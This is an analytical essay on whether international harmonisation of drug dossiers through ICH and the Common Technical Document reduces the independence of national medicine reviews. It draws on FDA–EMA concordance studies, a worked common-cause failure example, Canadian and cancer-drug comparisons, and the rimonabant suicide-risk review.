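# Shared drug dossiers and international harmonisation: do national medicine reviews still check one another?

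## The common drug dossier and what independent review means

A drug regulator is a public authority that decides whether a company may sell a medicine, for which patients and with what warnings. The company, or sponsor, runs or pays for the studies and submits the results when it applies for approval. The regulator's staff (doctors, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists) judge whether the medicine works, whether its harms are acceptable given its benefits, and whether the factory can make consistent batches. They can ask questions, inspect hospitals and plants, demand another study, or refuse approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both reviews and decides. For most new medicines in the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application and the European Commission issues the decision. In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices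 Agency (PMDA) reviews and the health ministry approves.

Modern review dates largely from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb malformations in thousands of newborns around 1960 and led governments to demand evidence of safety before sale. Each government set its own requirements, and by the 1980s a company that wanted to sell one medicine on three continents had to meet three sets of them. Differences in detail added years to the process. For long-term medicines, European authorities accepted a six-month toxicity study in dogs, while the FDA wanted twelve months, so a company that had finished a European study might have to start again for the American market. Japanese authorities generally expected trials in Japanese patients.

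This repetition was expensive and used more animals and volunteers for little new knowledge. It also meant that regulators in different countries looked at partly different evidence, which companies had collected under different rules, so an error in one study or a gap in one country's rules did not necessarily affect the other reviews. Harmonisation has removed much of the repetition, but it is harder to measure how much of this unplanned cross-checking was lost as well.

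### How ICH makes a guideline

In April 1990 the regulators and the research-based drug companies of Europe, Japan and the United States set up a joint body to harmonise the three regions' drug rules. It is now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH); until 2015 the C stood for Conference. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*, the founding members were three regulators (the European Commission, the FDA and the Japanese health ministry) and three trade associations (EFPIA for Europe, PhRMA for the United States and JPMA for Japan). ICH produced nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade and had nearly 70 by 2021. They cover product quality, safety in the laboratory and in animals, efficacy in people, and a mixed group of topics that includes the format of the application.

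A guideline passes through five steps. Once the members have agreed on a topic, a working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document, and the group's topic leads sign it. That completes Step 1. Step 2 has two halves: all members, the industry associations included, reach consensus on the technical document (2a), and the regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline (2b). At Step 3 the regulators put the draft out for comment in their own regions and the working group discusses what came back. The regulators adopt the final text at Step 4. At Step 5 each of them puts it into effect at home; in the European Union that job falls to the EMA's committee for human medicines, which turns the finished text into a European guideline. The process is slow. ICH issued the draft of its new guideline on stability testing, the studies that show how long a medicine keeps,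 in April 2025 and published the final version on 26 November 2026 with several changes, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). (RAPS is the professional society for people who handle drug applications.)

Regulators have gained power in this process. Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin (2018) write in *Transnational pharmacogovernance* that regulators and trade associations made decisions together for the first 25 years. When they could not reach consensus, they voted, and each side had the same number of votes. Industry representatives could propose topics and chaired some committees. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers & Associations (IFPMA), the industry's world body in Geneva, first housed and funded the secretariat. In 2012 ICH reserved the committee chairs for regulators and gave them the final say on adopting guidelines.

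A larger reform followed on 23 October 2015, when ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. Its main decision-making body is an Assembly of all members, and a Management Committee handles money and administration. Membership fees replaced the industry's direct funding, and only regulators may vote on adopting a guideline. The reform also allowed regulators from outside the founding regions to join, which ICH (2015) presented as the step that would make it "a truly global initiative". IFPMA remains as a Standing Observer, which can place experts in working groups but has no vote, according to IFPMA's *How we are contributing to global pharmaceutical standards* (2024).

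ICH grew from 8 Members in 2015 to 18 in June 2021. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, reported in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) that ICH had 25 Members and 43 Observers after its Assembly in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026. On 17 November 2026 the Assembly admitted Hong Kong as the twentieth regulatory member, according to *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026), a notice from the city's government. Adding Hong Kong to the June total gives 26 Members, of which twenty are regulators and six are industry associations.

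To become an ICH member, a national regulator must already have put at least three ICH guidelines into practice, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials, according to a report on Nigeria's admission by the Nigerian outlet SBE News (2025). A regulator therefore adopts some of the common rules before it can vote on the rest.

### The five modules

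The guidelines set out which studies companies should run and how. The Common Technical Document (CTD), which ICH agreed in 2000, specifies only where in the application each piece of evidence goes. An electronic version, the eCTD, followed in 2003. The CTD has five modules, and the sponsor is responsible for all of them.

| Module | What it holds | Who produces it | Common or regional |
|---|---|---|---|
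| 1 | Application forms, proposed label, local certificates | The sponsor's regulatory staff for that region | Regional |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of Modules 3, 4 and 5 | The sponsor's experts and medical writers | Common |
| 3 | Quality: how the sponsor makes, tests and stores the medicine | The sponsor's manufacturing staff and suppliers | Common, with a short regional part |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | The sponsor's own laboratories or contractors | Common |
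| 5 | Clinical study reports and related material | The sponsor or contractors, from data that hospitals collect | Common |

Module 1 varies by region because laws and languages differ. American and European labels have different headings, and each authority has its own forms. Module 3, which covers quality, is nearly uniform, with a section at the end for local requirements. A supplier of the active ingredient may send confidential details of its process directly to the regulator, so the regulator knows things about the product that the sponsor does not. ICH is now revising the layout of Module 3, and a draft had reached Step 2 by May 2025, according to NSF's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) update* (2025).

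Modules 4 and 5 make up most of the dossier. A clinical study report is the sponsor's full account of one trial. It covers the trial's plan, conduct and results, has long appendices, and often runs to thousands of pages. An application for a new medicine contains many of these reports, although the decision usually rests on one or two pivotal trials. Doctors at the trial sites record what happens to their patients. The sponsor, or a contract research organisation (CRO) it pays, gathers those records into a database, analyses them and writes the report. CROs and commercial laboratories also do much of the animal work in Module 4, and the regulator chooses none of the laboratories that contribute to the dossier.

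A reviewer usually begins with Module 2, because the full dossier can run to several hundred thousand pages. The module contains overviews, which are short critical essays in which the sponsor's experts argue that the evidence supports approval. ICH suggests about 30 pages for the clinical overview. The overviews are supported by longer factual summaries, 50 to 400 pages on the clinical side, and these are supported by the full reports in the later modules. Links in the electronic version let a reviewer go from a sentence in the overview to the table behind it. In 2016 ICH also fixed the order in which the clinical overview should discuss benefits and risks. Assessors in Tokyo, Amsterdam and Washington therefore commonly read the sponsor's argument about whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, in much the same words, before they read any other full argument on the question.

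A reviewer who doubts a claim in the summary can still check it against the underlying reports, which are in the dossier. The CTD sets how evidence is organised and does not limit what a regulator may demand. The FDA or the PMDA can still insist on an extra trial, which would then appear in Module 5 for that region only. The common format made it easier to send the same evidence everywhere, and companies do so.

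### The promise and the charge

ICH's stated purpose is public health, and the first item under it is the "prevention of unnecessary duplication of clinical trials". Another is to cut animal testing "without compromising safety and effectiveness". Neither aim requires a lower standard of proof, and the case for them is serious. A second trial that asks a settled question gives some patients a placebo or a worse treatment just to meet a formality. Patients in smaller markets wait longer if a company must do new studies to reach them. Common rules can also raise minimum standards. ICH's 1996 guideline on good clinical practice set out the duties of investigators, monitors, sponsors and ethics boards, and a regulator with few staff could adopt it instead of writing its own.

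Critics object that industry helps write the rules it must then meet. The legal scholars Ayelet Berman and Stéphanie Dagron have both made this criticism of ICH. Wiktorowicz and colleagues describe how the process works, drawing on official documents and 26 interviews with regulators and others around them. Companies had complained that differing national rules were trade barriers that raised their costs, and ICH was partly a response. Industry's experts do most in the early stage, when the working group drafts the technical document. Outsiders may comment on drafts, but only if they know that the comment period is open. The usual justification for industry's role is its technical expertise, and this has some merit, since the people who have run most of the trials work for companies.

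Some of the criticism is out of date, because regulators now hold the vote. The same study also reported that regulators and industry had equal numbers of seats in the Assembly after the reform, but ICH's own member list for June 2021 showed twelve regulators and six industry associations, and the regulators' lead has grown since then. The criticism of Step 2a is harder to answer, because industry must still join the consensus on the technical document before regulators turn it into a draft. Regulators can change the text afterwards, but by then industry has helped to frame the question and write the first answer.

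A flawed process does not prove that any particular rule is wrong, and the length of toxicity studies shows how hard that is to settle. Wiktorowicz and colleagues tabulate standards before and after ICH. One jurisdiction had required chronic toxicity studies of 18 months and another of 12, and both reduced this to six. ICH's 1998 guideline set six months for rodents and nine for other species, after its experts compared older studies of different lengths. Companies see a chance to run one dog study instead of two, while critics see longer requirements being abandoned. Which of them is right depends on how often a harm appears only after the ninth month, and the later dispute over cancer tests in mice depended on the same kind of evidence. Both sides can agree that if the missing months matter for some drug, every regulator that accepts the shorter study will miss the same harm.

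### Four layers of independence

Two reviews can be independent in some respects but not in others, and there are four to consider.

- Evidence. Reviews are independent in their evidence if they rest on different studies, with different patients, laboratories and instruments.
- Test standards. Reviews are independent in their standards if separate bodies chose the rules on which tests a company must run, for how long, and what result counts as a pass.
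- Analysis. Reviews are independent in their analysis if each agency's own staff work through the material and redo the calculations that matter, ideally from patient-level data (the records of each trial participant), without taking over the sponsor's conclusions or another agency's.
- Verdict. Reviews are independent in their verdict if each agency weighs benefit against harm for itself and is free to decide differently on the same facts.

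The common dossier has its greatest effect on evidence. Once a company can file the same Modules 2 to 5 everywhere, it has little reason to run a second programme of trials, and ICH's 2017 guideline on multi-regional trials was meant to make a single global programme acceptable in more regions.

ICH's guidelines do the same for standards, and regulators keep to them closely. A survey that ICH commissioned in 2024 found that the European authorities apply the guidelines "without introducing unjustified modifications", according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation*. The survey relied on what authorities declared and what companies perceived, and the two matched. Such a survey treats departures from the common rule as gaps. They are obstacles for companies, but they may be useful if one country's rule catches what another's lets through. In 2018, according to Wiktorowicz and colleagues,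 the FDA still used its own standard for periodic safety reports, and rules on monitoring medicines after approval differed a good deal between jurisdictions.

Each agency chooses and funds its own analysis. The CTD does not limit agencies to the summaries in Module 2. An agency can recalculate the sponsor's results from the raw records, read the summaries carefully, or practise reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment in place of part or all of its own. Even with harmonisation, the final decision is still legally national, or European in the EU's case.

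In November 2026 Hong Kong committed itself to ICH's common standards as a full member. Its government also planned to open a Centre for Medical Products Regulation the following month, to build its own capacity to evaluate new drugs. The city's reviews will have more standards in common with other regulators' reviews but, if the centre works as planned, will depend less on those regulators' analysis.

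Separating these layers matters when interpreting agreement between agencies. Anyone can see whether two agencies reached the same verdict, but agreement can come from any layer. Two agencies that approve the same drug may each have examined the trial closely and found it sound, or they may both have relied on the same mistaken table.

### Five regulators and one hidden defect

Suppose five regulators review a medicine with a serious defect, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Each additional regulator cuts that chance by a factor of five.

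Now suppose that 5% of such defects cannot be seen in the dossier, perhaps because a laboratory invented its results or the guideline required no test that would have revealed the harm. All five regulators miss these. If each regulator's overall miss rate is still 0.2, its miss rate for the other 95% of defects must be (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.158. The chance that all five miss a defect is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁵, which is 5.01%.

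| Number of regulators | All miss, independent reviews | All miss, 5% of defects invisible in the dossier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.01% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 5.00% |

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. It is why they distrust a backup pump that runs off the same power line as the main one. Here only a quarter of each regulator's misses come from the shared cause, but all five regulators miss the same problem about 150 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a second regulator still helps a lot and a third helps somewhat, but a sixth or any later one would add almost nothing.

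The numbers are invented for illustration; nobody has measured either of them for real agencies. The pattern depends little on the exact values, because the bottom of the right-hand column always settles at whatever share of defects the dossier hides. One might object that the example is unfair to harmonisation, since good common rules ought to make each review better than it would have been alone. That is a fair objection, and the example can absorb a surprising amount of it. Five fully independent regulators would have to miss the defect about 55% of the time each, worse than a coin toss, before they did as badly together as the five who share a dossier. (Regulators were never fully independent, of course, even in the 1980s.)

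The problem would also be hard to notice from outside. Someone who compared only two of these agencies would find that both missed a defect 7.4% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. In a sample of a few dozen drugs, that difference could be mistaken for chance.

In both columns, a patient's own regulator misses one defect in five. The columns differ in the chance that someone somewhere raises an alarm. An alarm helps other countries only if their regulators hear of it and act on it.

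Only new evidence can reduce the 5%, however many regulators read the same dossier. If just one of the five had its own source, such as a laboratory inspection or a further trial, that gave it an even chance of catching a defect the dossier hides, the probability that all five miss a defect would halve to about 2.5%.

The example also simplifies by assuming that a defect is visible either to every agency or to none. In practice, many defects are in an appendix to one study report or in patient records that the sponsor supplies only on request. An agency that reads only the summaries in Module 2 will miss them, but one whose statisticians reanalyse the trial from the patient-level data can find them. The number of defects that every agency misses therefore depends partly on how much detail each one examines.

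## How often the American and European agencies reach the same decision

Nobody can count the defects that every regulator missed, so researchers instead measure concordance, the share of applications on which two agencies reach the same decision. Concordance covers only the verdict, one of the four layers of independence. The published figures for the FDA and the EMA are high, and the EMA has presented them as a result of closer cooperation.

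### The joint study of 107 applications

Staff of the two agencies wrote the best-known comparison together. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*, examined 107 applications on which both agencies had reached an outcome, covering 2014 to 2016. They compared whether each agency approved the medicine, what type of approval it gave and which patients the approval covered, and looked for the reasons behind any difference. They relied mostly on the agencies' published reports of their own reviews.

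The first decisions matched on 98 of the 107 applications, or 92% (the study's abstract gives 91%). Both agencies approved 90 medicines, and both withheld approval from eight. The EMA alone initially approved eight of the other nine, according to *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019). The FDA alone approved the remaining one, the myeloma drug ixazomib.

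| First decision | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA approved | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| EMA did not approve | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 16 | 107 |

Sponsors can resubmit to the FDA or ask the EMA to re-examine a negative opinion. When Kashoki and colleagues counted these later rounds, agreement rose to 98%. The agencies still differed on only two medicines, corifollitropin alfa (for infertility) and ataluren (for Duchenne muscular dystrophy), which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not. Brennan writes that the FDA eventually approved all eight of the medicines it had first turned down, which is hard to reconcile with those two exceptions.

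Part of the early gap comes from how each agency handles doubts. The EMA can pause the review clock to ask the sponsor questions and wait for more data before it decides. The FDA often responds to the same doubts with a refusal, and the sponsor then resubmits for a second review cycle. In most of the cases that the FDA approved in a second cycle, the sponsor had given it the extra data that the EMA had already received during its first review. Several of the eight splits therefore arose because the agencies asked for the same data at different stages.

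According to the EMA, the most common cause of the remaining differences was that the agencies drew different conclusions about whether the medicine worked. The next most common was that sponsors had submitted different clinical data to the two agencies. A law-firm summary co-written by Paquet lists doubts about the integrity of the data, the quality of the product, the manufacturing process, and the sponsor's compliance with good manufacturing practice as lesser causes.

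The study covered a short period and left out important categories of biological medicines. It also included only medicines that sponsors had submitted to both agencies, a limitation that is easy to underestimate.

### How much agreement chance would produce

Agencies approve most of the applications they decide, so any two will agree most of the time, whatever their reasons. Suppose two agencies each approved 90% of applications at random, independently and without reviewing them. On average, both would approve 81% of applications (0.9 × 0.9) and both would refuse 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%.

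The joint study provides real approval rates for the same calculation. The EMA approved 98 of 107 applications at the first attempt and the FDA approved 91. If the agencies' decisions were independent, both would approve about 83.3 applications (98 × 91 / 107) and both would turn down about 1.3 (9 × 16 / 107). They would therefore agree by chance on roughly 85 of the 107 applications (79%).

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which gives the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two judges achieved:

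κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.916 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.60. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, so the agencies' agreement was about three-fifths of the way from chance to complete agreement. The estimate is imprecise because the sample contains only nine disagreements. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.85.

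A second review is most useful when something is wrong with the medicine, so the refusals are worth examining separately. At least one agency initially withheld approval from 17 of the applications, and both did so for eight of them. Eight of 17 is well below 92%, but it is six times what chance would produce.

The final figure of 98% is harder to interpret than the initial 92%. If the eight medicines that both agencies first turned down never reached either market, kappa rises to about 0.88. If both agencies later approved all eight, the EMA approved every medicine in the sample, so its approvals give no information, and kappa falls to zero even though the agencies still agree on 105 of 107 applications. Some of the rise from 92% to 98% also reflects the persistence of sponsors, who have a strong reason to keep answering objections until both agencies approve.

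### Agreement on a sound drug and agreement on an error

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it does not distinguish agreement on correct decisions from agreement on the same mistakes. It would be 1 for two agencies that made no errors and used entirely separate evidence, and also 1 if one agency copied the other's decisions.

Telling these apart requires knowing which decisions were right, which no concordance study records. Suppose the dossiers for five of the 90 medicines that both agencies approved conceal a serious harm. The table above would be the same, and the researchers would count all five as successes of alignment.

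The small number of medicines also makes a shared blind spot hard to detect. Suppose 20 of the 107 had been defective. At the miss rates in the invented example, two independent agencies would both have approved an average of 0.8 defective medicines, and two agencies with a shared blind spot would both have approved 1.5. That difference would be too small to notice, even for someone who knew which medicines were defective.

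Kashoki and colleagues noticed that the FDA and the EMA raised remarkably similar questions about the science and the interpretation of the data when they reviewed the same applications. This is better evidence than the percentages, and it counts in the agencies' favour, because two sets of assessors who found the same weak points had probably both read well past the sponsor's overview. But this evidence only covers weaknesses that the dossier reveals, and assessors at both agencies also learn from common guidelines to look in the same places.

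Zaide Frias, then head of human medicines evaluation at the EMA, attributed the convergence to dialogue and cooperation with the FDA since 2003, but said that each agency evaluates applications independently. Both statements may well be true. But to the extent that contact between the agencies produced the agreement, a patient learns less from the second approval than if the two had never spoken.

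### What gets counted

Estimates of how often the FDA and the EMA agree range from 29% to 98%, depending on which decisions the researchers include. The conference abstract *EMA vs FDA approvals of innovative medicines*, at the low end, covered every indication (a medicine for a particular use) that at least one of the agencies approved between April 2021 and April 2026. The FDA's own comparison of generic medicines, near the high end, covered products that the same applicant had submitted to both agencies. The FDA did not check whether the two submissions contained similar data.

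The American and European agencies agreed on nearly two-thirds of requests for special status early in a medicine's development, either the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation or its European counterpart, PRIME. *Study: High concordance in breakthrough therapy, PRIME decisions* (Schneider, 2022) reported this agreement as high. At that stage the evidence is thin, and an agency has less reason to say yes by default. If each agency granted about half of the requests, they would agree on about 50% by chance.

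| Study | What it counted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kashoki and colleagues | Applications that both agencies decided, 2014–2016 | 92% at first, 98% in the end |
| FDA | Generics that one applicant submitted to both agencies, 2017–2020 | 95% |
| Ding and colleagues | American approvals for rare diseases, 2011–2023 | 67% also authorised in the EU |
| Schneider | Requests for Breakthrough Therapy or PRIME status | Nearly two-thirds |
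| *EMA vs FDA approvals of innovative medicines* | Indications that at least one agency approved, 2021–2026 | 29% approved by both |

The rare-disease figures help explain the low numbers. The United States and the EU both give companies incentives to develop "orphan" drugs, which treat conditions too rare to be commercially attractive otherwise. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, followed 814 American orphan approvals into Europe. By the end of 2023 the EU had authorised 543 of them, 308 without orphan status. That difference in status is a disagreement about incentives and gives little evidence of whether the medicine works. The other 271 had no European authorisation. The odds that an American orphan approval had a European counterpart were about a third lower for approvals from 2017 to 2023 than for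 those from 2011 to 2016.

The EMA had refused only nine of the 271 medicines, so the total is not good evidence that European reviewers have become harder to convince. Sponsors withdrew 11 applications before a decision, 17 medicines had lost an earlier authorisation through withdrawal and two through suspension, and 30 gained authorisation in 2024 or 2025. Ding and colleagues conclude by elimination that companies never submitted most of the remaining 202 for the use in question, perhaps for commercial reasons. The odds of holding a European authorisation were less than half as high for small and medium-sized companies as for large ones.

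The same numbers give a figure closer to Kashoki's. Counting medicines that later left the market, the EMA had authorised 562 of these indications by the end of 2023 and refused nine, and companies had withdrawn applications for 11. The EMA had therefore authorised about 97% of the American-approved indications that companies had submitted and that were no longer under review. The growing gap between the two markets affects patients, but the agencies' judgement accounts for little of it.

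However, a company that expects a refusal may never apply, and its absence then looks like a commercial choice. Some of the 202 may be such cases, but it is hard to tell from the records which ones. For *Regulatory Processes for Rare Disease Drugs* (2024), the National Academies had to ask the FDA for figures on the applications it had received, because these were not public. The analysts hired for the report could not always confirm that a company had never applied. Where they found no information, they assumed it had not.

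Agencies that approve the same drug can still disagree about who should take it. *FDA Approves Drugs Before EMA and Swissmedic, Comparison Finds* (Brennan, 2018) reports that, of 134 drugs the FDA, the EMA and Swissmedic all approved between 2007 and 2016, only about a quarter had similar indications at all three agencies. Some of those differences may be only in wording. A later study compared the approved indications of 263 drugs that all three had approved with the patients in the pivotal trials. According to *Study: FDA more likely to approve drugs for broader populations than EMA, Swissmedic* (Al-Faruque, 2025), all three agencies tended to approve drugs for a wider group than the sponsor had tested, the FDA most of all. The added patients were usually those too frail for the trial.

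### Whether the agencies read the same evidence

Much of the literature assumes that the FDA and the EMA judge the same file. In *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances*, Kühler, Bujar and colleagues assume that the agencies receive very similar or even identical data packages. Kühler worked for the drug company Sanofi, so he was well placed to know what companies send. If the assumption is correct, any difference between the agencies' decisions must come from their analysis or their judgement.

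Kashoki and colleagues had already found exceptions. Companies more often applied in the United States first, and by the time an application reached the EMA it often included another trial or, particularly in cancer, longer follow-up of the same one. With the fuller data, the EMA was more likely to grant a standard approval or a broader indication. The FDA gave 12 of 25 cancer applications accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence and requires later confirmation, while the EMA used its nearest equivalents for seven. For the eight blood disease applications, the figures were five and two respectively.

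The strongest evidence against the premise that both agencies review the same dossier comes from cell and gene therapies, treatments made from living cells or genetic material. Craven (2025), in *Study: Sponsors often submit different clinical evidence to FDA, EMA*, reported that Magdi Elsallab of Harvard Medical School and colleagues compared the trials in 20 applications that sponsors had submitted to both agencies. Sponsors submitted 20 of the 24 trials to both agencies, but only four of those 20 had the same clinical evidence in both submissions.

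The FDA and EMA reported different numbers of patients in 13 of the 20 trials. The difference was more than 10% in eight trials, and in those eight the EMA usually had the larger number. The result on the main measure of benefit differed in 13 of the 19 trials where it could be compared, by more than 10% in six. In four trials, the EMA reported a comparison group that appeared in neither the FDA's version nor the public trial registry. Elsallab's team had no access to the sponsors' correspondence with the agencies, and that correspondence might explain some of the differences. Cell and gene therapy trials are also unusually small, so a few extra patients can change a result substantially.

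The other 16 trials did not give the agencies independent evidence, though. Both agencies reviewed the same trials, run by the same sponsors, but at different times or through different analyses. A later or larger set of results can reveal a benefit that fades or a side effect that takes time to appear. It offers little protection against a hospital that invented patients, a faulty laboratory instrument or a badly chosen measure, because those faults are in both sets of results.

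When two agencies hold different results for one trial, there is also a missed opportunity, because someone could compare the results and ask the sponsor why they differ. Elsallab and colleagues treat the differences mainly as a reason for more harmonisation, with standard trial designs and reporting. That would give both agencies better-organised evidence, but it would also remove a discrepancy that might have prompted a question.

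### Cancer drugs in four jurisdictions

Cancer medicines allow a closer test, because the FDA often approves them first on early data and other agencies then review much the same case. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) took 36 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA gave expedited approval between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency, and looked for later approvals by the EMA, the PMDA and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). For each later approval, they checked whether the agency had also used an expedited route and whether it relied on the same pivotal trial. Where it did rely on the same trial, they compared the patients counted, the main measure of benefit and the data cut-off (the date after which new results are left out of the analysis).

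The answers place each approval on a scale of six levels:

| Basis of the later approval | Expedited approval | Standard approval |
|---|---|---|
| Same pivotal trial, with the same patients, measure and cut-off | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Same pivotal trial, with at least one of these different | Level 2 | Level 5 |
| Different pivotal trial | Level 3 | Level 6 |

Kim and colleagues describe Levels 1 to 6 as increasingly misaligned, but higher levels also mean more independent reviews. At Level 1, a flaw in the trial fully affects both agencies' reviews, while at Level 3 or Level 6 the second agency has at least some evidence of its own.

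By the end of January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of the 36, the TGA 20 and the PMDA 15. The researchers found review documents for 18 of the Australian approvals. The TGA used the expedited route for 72% of these and closely matched the FDA's reading of the same trials, although it received its applications more than 600 days after the FDA did. The EMA used an expedited route about as often, in 71% of cases, but it often counted a broader group of patients or used a later data cut-off (by a median of 136 days). Companies had applied to the EMA a median of only 27 days after applying to the FDA, so much of the newer data presumably arrived during the longer European review. The PMDA approved 14 of its 15 by the standard route and relied on separate analyses of Japanese patients.

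The three agencies rarely departed from the FDA on the choice of main measure. Of the 39 pivotal trials behind the American approvals, 37 measured the share of patients whose tumours shrank. None used survival as its main measure, and 34 had no comparison group. The trials that the other agencies accepted were broadly similar. If tumour shrinkage turns out to be a poor guide to how long patients taking one of these drugs live, reviewing data from a later cut-off or a few more patients will not have revealed the problem.

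The study compared only approvals. The researchers left a case out of the scale if the later agency had approved nothing, and they did not separate refusals from applications that companies never made. The study therefore shows that agencies that approve a drug often do so for slightly different reasons, but it cannot show how often a later agency reviewed the American case and was not persuaded.

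### Canada and the drugs that others approved

Health Canada considered 272 new active substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257. In *New drug submissions in Canada*, Lexchin (2023), a physician and long-standing critic of drug regulation, looked up what the FDA and the EMA had done with the 15 that Health Canada did not approve at first. In most of these cases, the sponsor had withdrawn its submission after Health Canada found deficiencies in its data.

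The FDA had reviewed seven of the 15 and approved all seven. The two agencies had similar information on four of them, including aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The EMA had reviewed ten. It approved six and refused two, and sponsors withdrew the other two. Lexchin found that Health Canada and the EMA had considered the same information in five cases and reached different outcomes in two of them. Most of the European and Canadian decisions came within a month or two of each other, so later data is unlikely to explain the different outcomes.

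Lexchin concludes that differences in data don't fully explain why regulators reach different decisions, and suggests that regulatory culture, the habits and expectations surrounding an agency in its own country, plays a part. That is possible, but Lexchin infers culture from the disagreements that remain once data, timing and indication seem to match, and the cases are few. The study also started from Canadian refusals, so it was bound to find many disagreements. Lexchin did not check what the other agencies decided about the 257 medicines that Health Canada approved, most of which they may well have approved too.

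The cases still matter because they show that one agency can raise concerns about a drug without settling the matter elsewhere. The sponsor of panobinostat, a myeloma drug, withdrew its Canadian application in June 2016 after Health Canada identified a major deficiency in the information it had supplied. The drug stayed on the American market for almost six more years. The gap was 32 months for the weight-loss drug lorcaserin. The company could not answer Health Canada's questions about the data, but American doctors went on prescribing the drug until 2020.

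In any comparison of this kind, a difference that looks like judgement may come from a table that only one agency saw. Lexchin judged two files similar if they matched on features such as the number of pivotal trials, their design, and the kind and number of patients. He worked from published summaries, and Elsallab's trials show how much the results of one trial can differ between two agencies. The surest way to find out whether a difference reflects judgement or data is to read both agencies' reviews of the same drug side by side.

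## Rimonabant and the Alzheimer's antibodies, judged differently on similar evidence

The EMA and the FDA reviewed largely the same trials of rimonabant, a weight-loss drug from the French company Sanofi-Aventis. The European Union authorised it on 19 June 2006 under the name Acomplia. On 13 June 2007 the FDA's panel of outside advisers voted 14–0 against approval. In October 2008 the EMA reversed its view and recommended suspending the authorisation.

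Rimonabant blocks the cannabinoid type 1 (CB1) receptor, through which cannabis stimulates appetite. These receptors are dense in parts of the brain that affect memory, movement and reward, so a drug that blocks them could plausibly disturb mood. Sanofi tested rimonabant for weight loss mainly in four trials called RIO (Rimonabant in Obesity), with about 6,600 patients in total. It ran a second group of trials, about as large, in people who wanted to stop smoking.

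### The harm that both agencies could see

In its 2006 assessment, the European Medicines Agency called psychiatric side effects the main safety issue with rimonabant, and its figures for the first year of the RIO trials support that judgement.

| First year of the RIO trials | Rimonabant 20 mg (2,503 patients) | Placebo (1,602 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Mood changes with depressive symptoms | 4.8% | 3.1% |
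| Depressive disorders | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Serious psychiatric events | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Stopped treatment because of a side effect | 13.8% | 7.2% |

The assessors also saw that the harm rose with the dose, and that Sanofi had excluded people with current depression from the trials. The animal studies gave little reassurance, because the animals' exposure to the drug was no higher than a patient's would be. The EMA concluded that safe use would have to depend more on the clinical data and on monitoring after approval.

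Its committee still judged the balance of benefits and risks positive for weight loss, by consensus, with warnings about major depression and antidepressants on the label. It rejected the other uses Sanofi had proposed. For type 2 diabetes, abnormal blood fats and "metabolic syndrome", this was mainly because the right trials were lacking. For smoking cessation, only one of the three short trials had succeeded, and the committee cited the psychiatric effects it had accepted for weight loss among its reasons for wanting better evidence on dose and duration.

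### What the FDA asked for

The FDA's reviewers noticed a possible excess of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the original application. The trials were not designed to measure either, so the only evidence was what doctors at the trial sites had happened to write down. The FDA asked Sanofi to have the cases assessed by Kelly Posner's group at Columbia University, which had done similar work on antidepressants. According to Xagena's *Rimonabant*, a reprint of the FDA's 2007 briefing text, Sanofi searched its database of side effects for events that needed more detail, went back to the source documents and sometimes to the trial sites, and wrote a narrative of each case. The Columbia assessors then classified 1,201 narratives without knowing which treatment each patient had taken.

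They judged 91 of these to be possibly or definitely suicidal. The FDA could not use some of the studies and treatment groups in its comparison, which left 74 cases from 13 trials: 46 on the 20 mg dose, eight on 5 mg and 20 on placebo. It estimated that the odds of such a case were 1.9 times as high on 20 mg as on placebo, and 1.8 times as high in the seven obesity trials alone. Healio's *FDA panel gives thumbs down to rimonabant* (2012) reports this as one additional case a year for every 300 patients treated.

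The ratio of 1.9 does not appear in the pooled raw rates. Of the 6,802 patients on 20 mg, 0.68% had a suicidal event, as did 0.69% of the 2,909 on placebo. These rates are nearly equal because the two groups came from different mixtures of trials. Half of the placebo cases occurred in two small trials of people with alcoholism or schizophrenia, who are at high risk whatever they take, while nearly half of the patients on 20 mg came from one smoking trial with few cases. An analyst therefore has to compare patients within the same trial, or at least within the same kind of trial. In the obesity trials, the relevant ones for a weight-loss drug, there were 21 cases among 2,786 patients on 20 mg (0.75%) and seven among 1,895 on placebo (0.37%).

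The FDA also looked outside the application, at American prescription records. These showed that about 580,000 people a year received one of four existing weight-loss drugs between 2004 and 2006, and that roughly 30% of them had an antidepressant prescription at the same time. The RIO trials had removed any patient who began taking an antidepressant, so they left out a large group of likely users who were also among the most likely to be harmed.

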